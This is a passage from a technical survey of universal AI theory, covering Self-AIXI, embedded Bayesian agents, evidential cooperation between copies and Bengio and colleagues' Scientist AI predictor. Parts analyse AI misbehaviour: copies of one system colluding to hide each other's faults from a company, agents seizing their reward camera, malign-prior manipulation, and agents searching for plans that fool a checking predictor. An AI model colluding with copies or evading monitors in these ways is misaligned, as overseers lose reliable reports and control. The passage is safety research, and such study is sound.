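Catt and colleagues took a smaller step in 2023 with Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It keeps AIXI's mixture of environments, ξ, and adds a mixture of policies, ζ, which predicts its future actions from its past ones. Where AIXI plans to the end of its life, Self-AIXI compares only its immediate actions, and assumes that afterwards it will behave as ζ predicts:

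$$a_t=\arg\max_a\,Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a)$$

Here *Q* is the expected value of taking action *a* after history *h* and then following ζ. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan in much the same way, since they plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

One-step planning can grow into long-range planning because the agent updates ζ on each improved action. Suppose a project pays 1 if the agent works on it for three days and nothing if it gives up. On the first day, the agent can take an odd job for 0.3 instead. If ζ assigns a 60% chance to the agent continuing on each of the two remaining days, the project's estimated value is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is more than 0.3, so the agent starts. On each later day, working is better than giving up, so it finishes. After several projects, ζ predicts that the agent will always finish, and the estimated value approaches the true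 value of 1.

If ζ begins at 50%, the project appears to be worth only 0.25, so the agent takes the odd job. It may do so every time, because it never observes itself on the second day of a project. AIXI would have started the project at once, because it would have calculated that continuing would be its best choice.

The proof that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI needs conditions that rule out such cases. One condition is that ζ gives positive weight to Self-AIXI's real policy (a "grain of truth"). Catt and colleagues assumed this without constructing a suitable ζ, and later work used reflective oracles to construct one. Another condition is that the predicted behaviour must not fall much further short of the best possible behaviour after actions the agent avoids than after those it takes. The example violates this condition because the shortfall is 0.75 after starting the project and zero after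 taking the odd job.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reports that mixtures with Solomonoff's prior fail this second condition, and that nobody has proved that any particular class meets it. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) likewise notes that Self-AIXI must still explore enough to learn about its environment. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the condition by making the agent plan further ahead as it ages. Planning two steps ahead would raise the project's estimated value from 0.25 to 0.5, which is enough for the agent to start it.

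Self-AIXI has a model of itself but keeps it separate from its model of the world. Its actions change only its beliefs about its own policy, and its percepts change only its beliefs about the environment. Self-AIXI therefore learns nothing about the second robot from observing its own choices.

### Embedded Bayesian agents

Meulemans and colleagues, a team mostly at Google that includes Hutter, remove this separation. Their hypotheses are "universes", each of which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent starts with a weight for every universe and updates the weights twice per step, once after acting and once after seeing the result. When it takes action *a* after history *h*, the weight of universe λ becomes

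$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

where ρ is the mixture of all universes.

Suppose the two warehouse robots meet in a narrow aisle. One of them gives a weight of 0.5 to a universe in which both keep left and 0.5 to a universe in which both keep right. If it keeps left, the weight of the second universe drops to 0 and the weight of the first rises to 1, so the robot becomes certain that the other is also keeping left. An ordinary Bayesian agent that treats the other robot's choice as independent would still put the chance at 50%.

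To choose an action, the agent considers each option, updates its beliefs as if it had taken that option, and computes the value it would then expect. Meulemans and colleagues call the best policy by this standard an embedded best response. For the calculation to work, the mixture must give every possible history a positive probability. If the agent were certain it would keep left, it could not evaluate keeping right, because updating on that action would mean dividing by zero.

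They measure how closely an agent resembles its surroundings by the degree of functional similarity. It compares the weight of a universe with the weight it would have if the agent's policy π and the environment ν were independent:

$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

In the aisle, the universe in which both robots keep left has a weight of 0.5. Each robot's policy of keeping left also has a weight of 0.5, so independent beliefs would give that universe a weight of 0.25. Its actual weight is twice that, which makes the similarity 1 bit. The bound on total prediction error in that universe is also 1 bit lower than with independent beliefs, though the bound may be loose and the actual error may fall by less. Averaged over the prior, coupled beliefs never predict worse than independent ones. In individual universes, an agent with coupled beliefs may take longer to learn, because it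 expects others to resemble it and has more to correct when they don't. If the similarity is zero in every universe, the embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one.

### The prisoner's dilemma between similar agents

Such beliefs can change what an agent does in a prisoner's dilemma. In Meulemans and colleagues' version, each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other receives 0.

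Let *p* be the chance that the other player cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and *q* the chance that the other player cooperates given that the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2*p*. Defecting is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when

$$p-q>\tfrac12$$

| Relation between the players | *p* | *q* | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
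|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exact copies | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Strongly similar | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| At the threshold | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Weakly similar | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Independent, and the other is usually cooperative | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

The difference between *p* and *q* matters, not how cooperative the other player is in general. The threshold depends on the payoffs. A difference of one third would be enough if mutual cooperation gave each player 0.75, mutual defection gave each 0.25, and a lone defector got 1.

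Agents rarely know that they are copies, so Meulemans and colleagues also examine two copies that must learn this. The agents play the game repeatedly but care only about the current round, so neither has the usual motive of keeping its partner's goodwill. Each assigns prior weight α to the other running exactly the same policy, and the remaining 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior over policies. Because the agents are in fact identical and break ties the same way, they make the same move in every round.

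Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects in each of the first *k* rounds if its opponent does too. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the agent's belief that the other is a copy is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

In this model, that belief also equals *p* − *q*, so each agent cooperates once it is more than 50% sure that it faces a copy. Suppose α is 5%, and $m_k$ starts at 100% and moves halfway to 1% each round.

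| Rounds of mutual defection | $m_k$ | Belief that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | Defect |
| 2 | 0.26 | 17% | Defect |
| 4 | 0.07 | 42% | Defect |
| 5 | 0.04 | 56% | Cooperate |

Both cooperate from the sixth round onwards and get 2 per round. If α, a number in their prior, had been below about 1%, the same two programs would have defected for ever and got 1 per round, because two independent agents that always defect would have remained the better explanation of what they saw.

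### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium in a single round, because the definition of that equilibrium assumes the other player's move would stay the same if one player switched. Meulemans and colleagues propose two definitions of equilibrium without this assumption.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its beliefs, and nothing that happens in play contradicts those beliefs. Mutual cooperation is such an equilibrium if each agent believes that the other would defect if it did. Meulemans and colleagues proved that embedded Bayes-optimal agents in a repeated game come within any chosen margin of a subjective embedded equilibrium. The agents must know the payoffs and see one another's moves, and their priors must contain a grain of truth about the universe they are in, including themselves.

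An embedded equilibrium also requires the players to agree on what a change of move would imply, so they share a probability distribution over the universes that are possible given how they are related, such as by having the same genes or code. A player considering an unexpected move uses this distribution to infer what the others would be doing. If the distribution holds the other players' policies fixed, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. The proof that agents approach an embedded equilibrium requires them all to use the same mixture of universes.

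The guarantee weakens when agents do not know the rewards in advance. Meulemans and colleagues proved that any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. It is enough for each agent to have a dogmatic prior that favours its present policy. In that setting, convergence to such an equilibrium is almost no evidence of how well the agents do.

### The reflective universal inductor

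These theorems require a class of universes that includes the agents themselves. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can provide one, and also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This is a mixture of programs that can query the mixture's own predictions. A program submits a history, a possible next bit and a threshold, and receives an answer indicating whether the mixture gives that bit a probability above the threshold. If the probability equals the threshold, the answer may be random, as with a reflective oracle.

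The definition is circular because the mixture depends on the programs' behaviour, which depends on the mixture's predictions. Meulemans and colleagues proved that at least one consistent solution exists for every suitable prior, but they do not know whether there is only one. An agent inside a universe can then use predictions from the same inductor that predicts the agent.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
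|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | The output of any chosen program | The next bit predicted by the whole mixture |
| Programs that stop producing output | The oracle assigns their missing probability to 0 or 1, partly arbitrarily | Their missing probability adds nothing |
| Priors | Agents can have different priors | All agents share one prior |
| Planning | Unlimited horizon | A limited number of steps, then the self-model |

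The planning limit arises because, for each bit of output, a program must set a maximum number of queries before it makes any. The inductor is closer to both Solomonoff's original predictor and a trained model that predicts the next item in a sequence. But Kosoy's objection to a shared reflective oracle applies more strongly to the inductor, because agents built by different people would also have to share a prior.

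### Whether a universal prior favours similar agents

Meulemans and colleagues argue that the agents in the repeated game have a principled reason to start with a high α. A universe with two identical agents has a shorter program than one with two different agents of similar complexity, because a single description covers both agents. Meulemans and colleagues also report a proof that under Solomonoff's prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, and that the prior includes universes with arbitrarily high similarity.

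This does not determine how large α is. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits and an instruction to reuse it takes 10. A universe with two copies of the agent then takes about 1,010 bits to describe, while one with the agent and a particular stranger of the same size takes about 2,000, so the universe with two copies gets about $2^{990}$ times more weight. But there are about $2^{1000}$ possible strangers of that size, along with many simpler ones. The total weight of all possible partners is of the order of 1, so the copy's share is roughly $2^{-10}$, or 0.1%.

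In the repeated game, 0.1% may be too little for cooperation. "Always defect" is a very short program, and if it takes 7 bits, its prior weight is about 0.8%. Two embedded agents with these numbers would defect forever. They would cooperate if the reference machine made copying shorter to describe than constant defection, so the outcome here also depends on the choice of universal machine, which is an old problem. The evidence for copying would be much stronger if the agents had matched each other through 50 varied moves, because independent agents that chose each move by a coin toss would do so with a probability of only $2^{-50}$.

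### Evidence or cause

The argument for cooperation fails under causal decision theory, because defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does. Meulemans and colleagues agree that neither player's move affects the other's, but their agents follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken.

They give two main reasons for this choice: it makes new forms of cooperation possible, and today's predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. Neither reason shows that the reasoning is correct. An agent that treats its own action as evidence can also misjudge what the action achieves. Suppose a worn motor makes a robot rest on 90% of days and earn 0.2 a day, while a sound motor makes it rest on 10% of days and earn 0.8. Resting adds 0.1 in both cases. If the robot considers both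 conditions equally likely, it values working at 0.74 and resting at 0.36, because resting suggests a worn motor. It therefore works, although resting would earn it 0.1 more with either motor.

Exact copies are a better case for evidential reasoning. Two identical deterministic programs that receive the same inputs must make the same move, so one cannot defect while the other cooperates. The causal argument includes that impossible outcome because it compares the agent's options with the other's move held fixed. The robot, by contrast, can rest with a sound motor. It therefore seems reasonable to treat an agent's choice as settling what an identical program does, but not the state of a motor.

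The embedded agent cannot draw this distinction because it uses only conditional probabilities. Functional decision theory, which evaluates a choice as the output of a computation that several agents may share, was designed to draw it, but Meulemans and colleagues set that theory aside as hard to formalise in their setting. Experience may not correct the mistake either. Once the robot never rests, resting has zero probability in the true universe, so only false universes count in the calculation of what resting would mean. Similarly, once two copies always cooperate, they never test the belief that sustains their cooperation, which is that defection would be met with defection.

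An ordinary Bayesian agent can cooperate because of a false belief about causes. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that does not know the structure of the game and gives a weight of α to an environment that copies its move. It cooperates under the same condition on α as the embedded agent, but it does so because it thinks its cooperation makes the other player cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues consider this hypothesis harder to justify than the existence of a similar agent. An observer who saw only the two agents' moves could not tell which belief led to the cooperation.

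### Meeting an agent that is different

An embedded agent that meets an unrelated one should end up defecting, provided it recognises the difference. If α starts at 60%, the agent cooperates in the first round and, against an opponent that always defects, receives 0 instead of 1. That single mismatch reduces the weight of the exact-copy hypothesis to zero, and the agent defects from then on.

Partial similarity is harder to judge because one mismatch does not refute it. The agent has to estimate *p* − *q* for situations it has not yet encountered, and agents that share some code may behave alike in one situation and differently in the next. A program could also copy the agent's behaviour for a hundred rounds, looking more and more like a twin, and then defect once for a payoff of 3 while the agent received nothing. Similar past behaviour supports cooperation only if it comes from a shared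 way of deciding that will also determine the next move.

### Cooperation against people's interests

Such agents could cooperate against people, although this is an inference from the theory and not one of its theorems. In the original story, the prosecutor loses when the prisoners cooperate. Suppose a company has two copies of one AI system check each other's work and relies on each to report the other's faults. Suppose also that the rewards match the game above, with silence as cooperation and reporting a fault as defection. If the copies were embedded agents that recognised their similarity, both would keep silent without communicating or making a deal.

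Raising the payoff for a lone reporter from 3 to 100 would not lead exact copies to report, since neither expects to be the only one reporting. They would still compare 2 for shared silence with 1 for shared reporting. The company would have to reward shared reporting more than shared silence, or use a checker whose decisions are less closely tied to those of the system it checks. With a payoff of 3 for a lone reporter, a checker would report if *p* − *q* were below one half.

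The inference applies only to agents that maximise expected reward by evidential reasoning, and a trained system may not do that even if it predicts its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues offer their agent as an idealised model of AI systems built on models that predict actions and observations together. This is a reason to test real systems for the behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the behaviour occurs in them. If it does, copies of one model would probably cooperate more easily with each other than with people, because the copies' decisions have more in common.

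## Honest prediction without a reward goal (2016–2026)

If two copies of an AI system keep silent about each other's faults, they may be predicting each other perfectly. An agent that takes over the camera supplying its reward has worked out where the reward comes from. In both cases the predictions are accurate, and the harm comes from using them to get reward.

AIXI's definition separates forecasts from choices. Its forecasts about the consequences of the actions it takes become accurate whether the predicted reward is high or low. Reward matters only in the choice of action, which the maxima in the equation determine. A designer could therefore keep the forecasts and delete the maxima. The result would be close to Solomonoff's predictor and would have no goal in the world. Knowledge-seeking agents also do without reward, but they still choose actions to get information.

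### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed building such a predictor, called Scientist AI, from neural networks. Yoshua Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, and Michael Cohen had earlier worked on the argument about the camera and on the agents with mentors.

The Scientist AI proposal is based on the claim that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, has no goals, and can act only by giving probabilities as answers. Under the proposal's definition, a chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns to match the frequencies in its data has no goal, but it acquires a preference if its designers give errors on one class double weight.

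The design has two parts. A world model generates theories about causes and weights them by how well they fit the data and how short they are, much as Solomonoff's prior does. An inference machine, a neural network, answers questions by approximating their weighted average forecast. If two theories are equally plausible, and one gives a drug a 40% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none, the answer should be 20%. With ordinary training, a network may learn to forecast from only one of the theories.

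Bengio and colleagues expect the world model to be much smaller than the inference machine. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. That network can learn from games generated by the rules, and an inference machine could similarly learn from examples generated by the world model. Nobody has yet shown that their proposed methods work at the scale of today's largest systems.

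Scientist AI would suggest the experiments with the highest expected information gain for researchers to carry out. It would also check the proposed actions of other AI systems and block the dangerous ones.

### How the predictor learns what is true

A network that learns to continue human writing learns what people would say, including their lies and mistakes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the proposal that tries to avoid this. The method labels every training record as either a factual observation, such as a measurement or a proof, or a communication act, meaning that somebody said something. In one of the paper's examples, a Flat Earth Society web page claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The predictor learns as a fact only that the page made this claim, and has to estimate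 whether the claim is true as a separate variable.

Suppose a chemical is equally likely to be safe or toxic. Its manufacturer would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% if it were toxic. If the manufacturer says the chemical is safe, the predictor should put the chance that it is safe at 51%. If an independent laboratory that is right 90% of the time reports that the chemical is safe, that report alone would justify 90%. A system that imitated either source would say only "safe".

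The predictor *Q* takes a context *x* and a statement *y*, and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

where $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ is the fixed set of *n* training records. The training objective reaches zero only if *Q* matches this target on every query. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest, in the sense that nothing except the evidence and the prior influences its answers. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

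A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved causes that could account for a record. When the record is of someone's claim, these causes must include the truth of that claim. This encourages the predictor to learn which claims are true, because one fact can explain many people's reports. But Bengio and colleagues have not built the system that would label the records. They also assume, without proof, that factual wording will keep its intended meaning in subjects where nearly all the data are things people said. They concede that a network might hold beliefs that it never puts into words.

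### What "disinterested" means

A predictor is disinterested if its training gives it no stake in the effects of its forecasts. The training process may not reward, rank or select a predictor for what happens, or is expected to happen, after someone releases its answers. This rules out saving several versions of the network and keeping the one whose forecasts later turn out best, or the one a company's customers like most.

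The predictor may still forecast the consequences of its own answers. If people observe those consequences, they can add them to the data for a new training run. The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes a plan that spans many answers harder to carry out.

Bengio and colleagues express the idea as a symmetry. Let σ be any relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

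$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)$$

for every such σ. If two futures differ only in ways that the prior treats as equivalent, the predictor must treat them the same.

In their example, a marker moves one place left or right at each step. The chance that it moves right equals the forecast the predictor releases, provided the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so the predictor could steer the marker without ever being wrong. If the prior treats left and right alike, swapping them is a permitted relabelling, so the forecasts for opposite positions, such as −3 and +3, must add up to 1.

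| Position | Forecast of a move right: no steering | Steering towards +5 | Steering towards 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| +3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Consistent with the symmetry? | Yes | No | Yes |

The symmetry excludes steering towards +5 but allows steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The protection the definition gives depends on how many symmetries the prior has.

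They prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. The posterior depends only on the prior and the data, and a relabelling changes neither. A half-trained network makes uneven errors and will usually fail the test, so they require the symmetry of the training process rather than of the network. They call this requirement strong and hard to check from a system's behaviour.

### How a forecast can block an action

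The predictor does not decide anything, so ordinary code around it has to do so. The designers describe a harmful event *H* in words. Before the code releases an answer, it asks the predictor how likely *H* is if it releases the answer and how likely if it withholds it. It then compares the log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{withhold})$$

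If Δ reaches a chosen threshold α, the code withholds the answer. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 if the code withholds the answer and 3 in 10,000 if it releases the answer. Δ is then about 1.1, so the code would withhold the answer if α were 0.5. The same rule can check an action that another AI system proposes.

Small risks can still accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01, all of them pass. If the increases add up, they total 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million chance of harm into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest a risk budget for a whole period of use, but leave the details for later. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but a system that advises ambulance crews might do harm by not answering.

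### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues first show that if the predictor converges to the exact posterior, and the checks would be adequate with that posterior, then the whole system becomes safe in the limit. This leaves open whether training might produce a dangerous predictor before it converges.

Their main theorem concerns this period. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, with the checks in place, raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering. They then sort all possible predictors into bands with about the same training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. At any point in training,

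$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\cdot R$$

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's starting values are random. *C* is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

The proof takes a few lines because the theorem assumes that *C* exists. The result is useful only if *C* × *R* is small. To show why *R* should be tiny, Bengio and colleagues describe a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If a random predictor has a 1% chance of making each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of making all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$.

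Bengio and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration. It depends entirely on independence, which the theorem does not assume. A predictor that had never learned to recognise one kind of manipulation could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If 1% of predictors had that flaw, the share would be 1%. They admit that the rarity argument can fail when harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises.

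They argue that *C* should be small because disinterested training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. This is plausible for a predictor that would have to pursue a hidden plan, but less convincing for a shared blind spot, which training could spread without any such signal. Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* in practice. Researchers could disprove a low estimate of *R* by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the estimate right.

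### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can change the event it describes. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if its customers stay calm. If someone publishes a forecast that puts the chance of failure above 60%, the customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of failure | Accurate? | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
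| 20% | 20% | Yes | 0.72 bits |
| 50% | 20% | No | 1.00 bits |
| 99% | 99% | Yes | 0.08 bits |

Both 20% and 99% are accurate, so an honest forecaster could publish either. A system selected for accurate forecasts would favour 99%, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues warned more generally in 2025 that a system that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable.

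The first remedy was to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the example, the answer is 20% if the customers stay calm without a forecast. The question has a single answer, but that answer may be wrong once someone publishes it. The method also fails if the imagined situation contradicts what the predictor knows, because the probability is then undefined and any answer would satisfy the training objective.

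In 2026, Bengio and colleagues instead have the predictor treat the release of a forecast as an action with consequences. A forecast *q* is consistent if the predictor would still give the probability *q* after accounting for its release. If several forecasts are consistent, the surrounding code picks one by a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the lowest risk of harm. Under that rule, the code would publish 20%. This answers the objection for the predictor, since disinterested training gives it no reason to prefer either forecast, but the choice now lies with the people who write the rule.

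Some events have no consistent forecast. Suppose a bank has a 90% chance of failing unless a regulator rescues it, which cuts the chance to 5%, and the regulator does so only when the forecast is above 50%. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the code could then publish the forecast closest to being consistent. Here that is 50%, which is 40 points too low, whereas 51% would be 46 points too high. The regulator then does nothing and the bank probably fails, though it would probably have survived if the forecast had been 51%. Choosing a forecast only for its accuracy can therefore still affect whether the bank fails.

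### The malign-prior argument

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be "malign" because it gives weight to programs containing agents who want to influence the prior's users. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops the argument with further examples.

Some short programs simulate a universe with simple laws, and such a universe might eventually contain intelligent life. Its inhabitants could work out that people elsewhere act on forecasts from the universal prior. They cannot reach those people, but the predictor's hypotheses include programs that simulate this universe and take their output from a part of it that the inhabitants control. The inhabitants could write an exact copy of the predictor's past data there, followed by a false continuation at the moment that matters to them.

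*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a high-stakes use of a predictor. People ask it which bits a person in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year, and they act on the answer without waiting for the year to pass, so anyone who controls the forecast controls the advice they follow.

How serious this is depends on the lengths of the programs. Suppose an honest program needs 300 bits for the laws of our universe and 200 more to locate the sensor that supplies the data. The other universe also needs 300 bits. Its inhabitants can choose a place for their output that takes only 50 bits to describe, but they share their efforts among so many targets that specifying this one takes another 100. The manipulative program is 50 bits shorter than the honest one, so it starts with about $10^{15}$ times the weight. Solomonoff's error bound still limits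 the number of wrong predictions, but even one may do harm if people act on it before they can check it.

Critics answer that if this sensor is important for a simple reason, an honest program can use the same reason to find it. If describing it as "the sensor whose forecasts people act on" takes 100 bits instead of 200, the honest program is 50 bits shorter than its rival. Nobody knows the real lengths, which also depend on the choice of universal machine.

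A second counterargument concerns computing power. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the inhabitants would have to understand the universal prior well enough to control it, with less computing power than is needed to use it. He doubts that this is possible. One reply is that programs often differ greatly in how efficiently they solve the same problem, so the inhabitants would need only a faster method than the predictor's.

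Cole Wyeth, who co-wrote the work on embedded agents, used to reject the argument for another reason. As he explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he thought the universal prior was the correct way to reason. If it gives serious weight to the possibility of being simulated, people should take that possibility seriously too, and then it is not an attack. He has since partly changed his mind.

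The simulators could influence AIXI without distorting any forecast about our world, because in their program they control the agent's reward. Suppose they promise a reward of 1 for obeying them and 0 for refusing, while in the real world obeying gives 0.5 and refusing gives 0.6. AIXI obeys once it gives their program a weight above about 9%. The threat works like a dogmatic prior that no designer put there.

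One commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that an agent could defeat the simulators by refusing to do what they want, since they would then have no reason to try. Another asks where the agent would get its model of the situation, if not from the prior. AIXI cannot adopt a policy of refusal because it maximises reward, and a pure predictor cannot because it makes no decisions.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues replied that hidden goals make a theory longer and so reduce its prior weight. This is a good argument against a theory that describes our world and then adds an agent to it. But Christiano's agents arise from simple laws without any added instructions, and the program that contains them may be shorter than the honest one. Bengio and colleagues also expect that a network with limited computing power will have none left for elaborate plans. That argument is stronger, because predicting a sensor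 by simulating a whole civilisation takes a lot of computing power.

The 2026 proposal assumes a neutral prior in which few theories support a harmful plan. Bengio and colleagues add that if a theory with a malicious agent did dominate, people could discover it by asking the predictor for explanations. The predictor would also assign a high probability to the agent's harmful acts, so the code would block more answers. This works if the theory's forecasts reveal the harm, but Christiano's agents would have a strong incentive to make those forecasts look reassuring too.

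The theorem offers no protection here, because it measures danger by the posterior's own forecasts. If manipulators controlled the posterior and it gave harm a low probability, a predictor that matched it perfectly would count as safe. Bengio and colleagues state separately that the exact posterior has to be adequate for the checks and that the theorem does not establish this, so they are assuming that the malign-prior problem does not arise.

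### When a predictor chooses actions

Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little code. A program can list the available actions, query the predictor for the expected reward after each, take the best one, and include the result in the next query. This loop restores the maximisation over actions that the designers removed from AIXI. If the queries are about the number a camera records, the loop has the same incentive as any other reward maximiser to take over the camera.

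Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that users could do this, on purpose or by accident. They proposed using a second copy of the predictor to check requests and answers for danger, and added that technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered the objection that a passive system could not compete with agents that run experiments and use tools, and replied that the surrounding code can do these things under explicit rules while the predictor stays disinterested. They left the safety of such a combined system, deliberate misuse, and the use of several predictors together to future work. Their argument therefore addresses whether a predictor might develop its own goals, but not what happens when somebody gives it one.

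Checking an agent's plans is also harder than answering a person's questions, because the agent may search for plans that pass. If the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million, an agent that submits ten million different harmful plans will get about ten approved. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee excludes queries designed to deceive the predictor.

The predictor also shares a weakness with AIXI, which may never learn the results of actions it doesn't take. If the checks wrongly block a harmless action, nobody sees its result, so the mistake can persist. Records of other people's experiments may provide the missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues assume that the predictor will eventually have enough data to learn everything about the world's causes that can be learned from observation, and that causal laws don't change over time. Those assumptions may be reasonable for chemistry,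 but they are harder to defend for the first actions of a new kind of AI system.

### Giving directions without reward

Reward lets people direct an agent towards things they cannot define. For example, someone can reward a robot whenever a room looks tidy without writing down what "tidy" means. A predictor can't be directed this way, so people have to express what they want as a question and include what they fear in the description of *H*.

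The predictor can help with vague descriptions by assigning probabilities to several possible meanings. Suppose a safety rule has three readings, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and an action breaks the rule only under the third. The chance of a violation is 10%, so a limit of 1% would block the action. An agent that considered only the most likely reading would take the action.

This doesn't help if the description omits the right meaning. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of *H* to people. They concede that a description able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but argue that theirs can be imperfect because it affects only the checks, not what the predictor learns. That is an advantage over a flawed reward, which shapes everything an agent does. The advantage is smaller when the predictor is checking a capable agent, which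 can look for harmful plans that the description doesn't cover. The predictor also answers only the queries it receives, so it gives no warning of a danger that nobody has thought to ask about.
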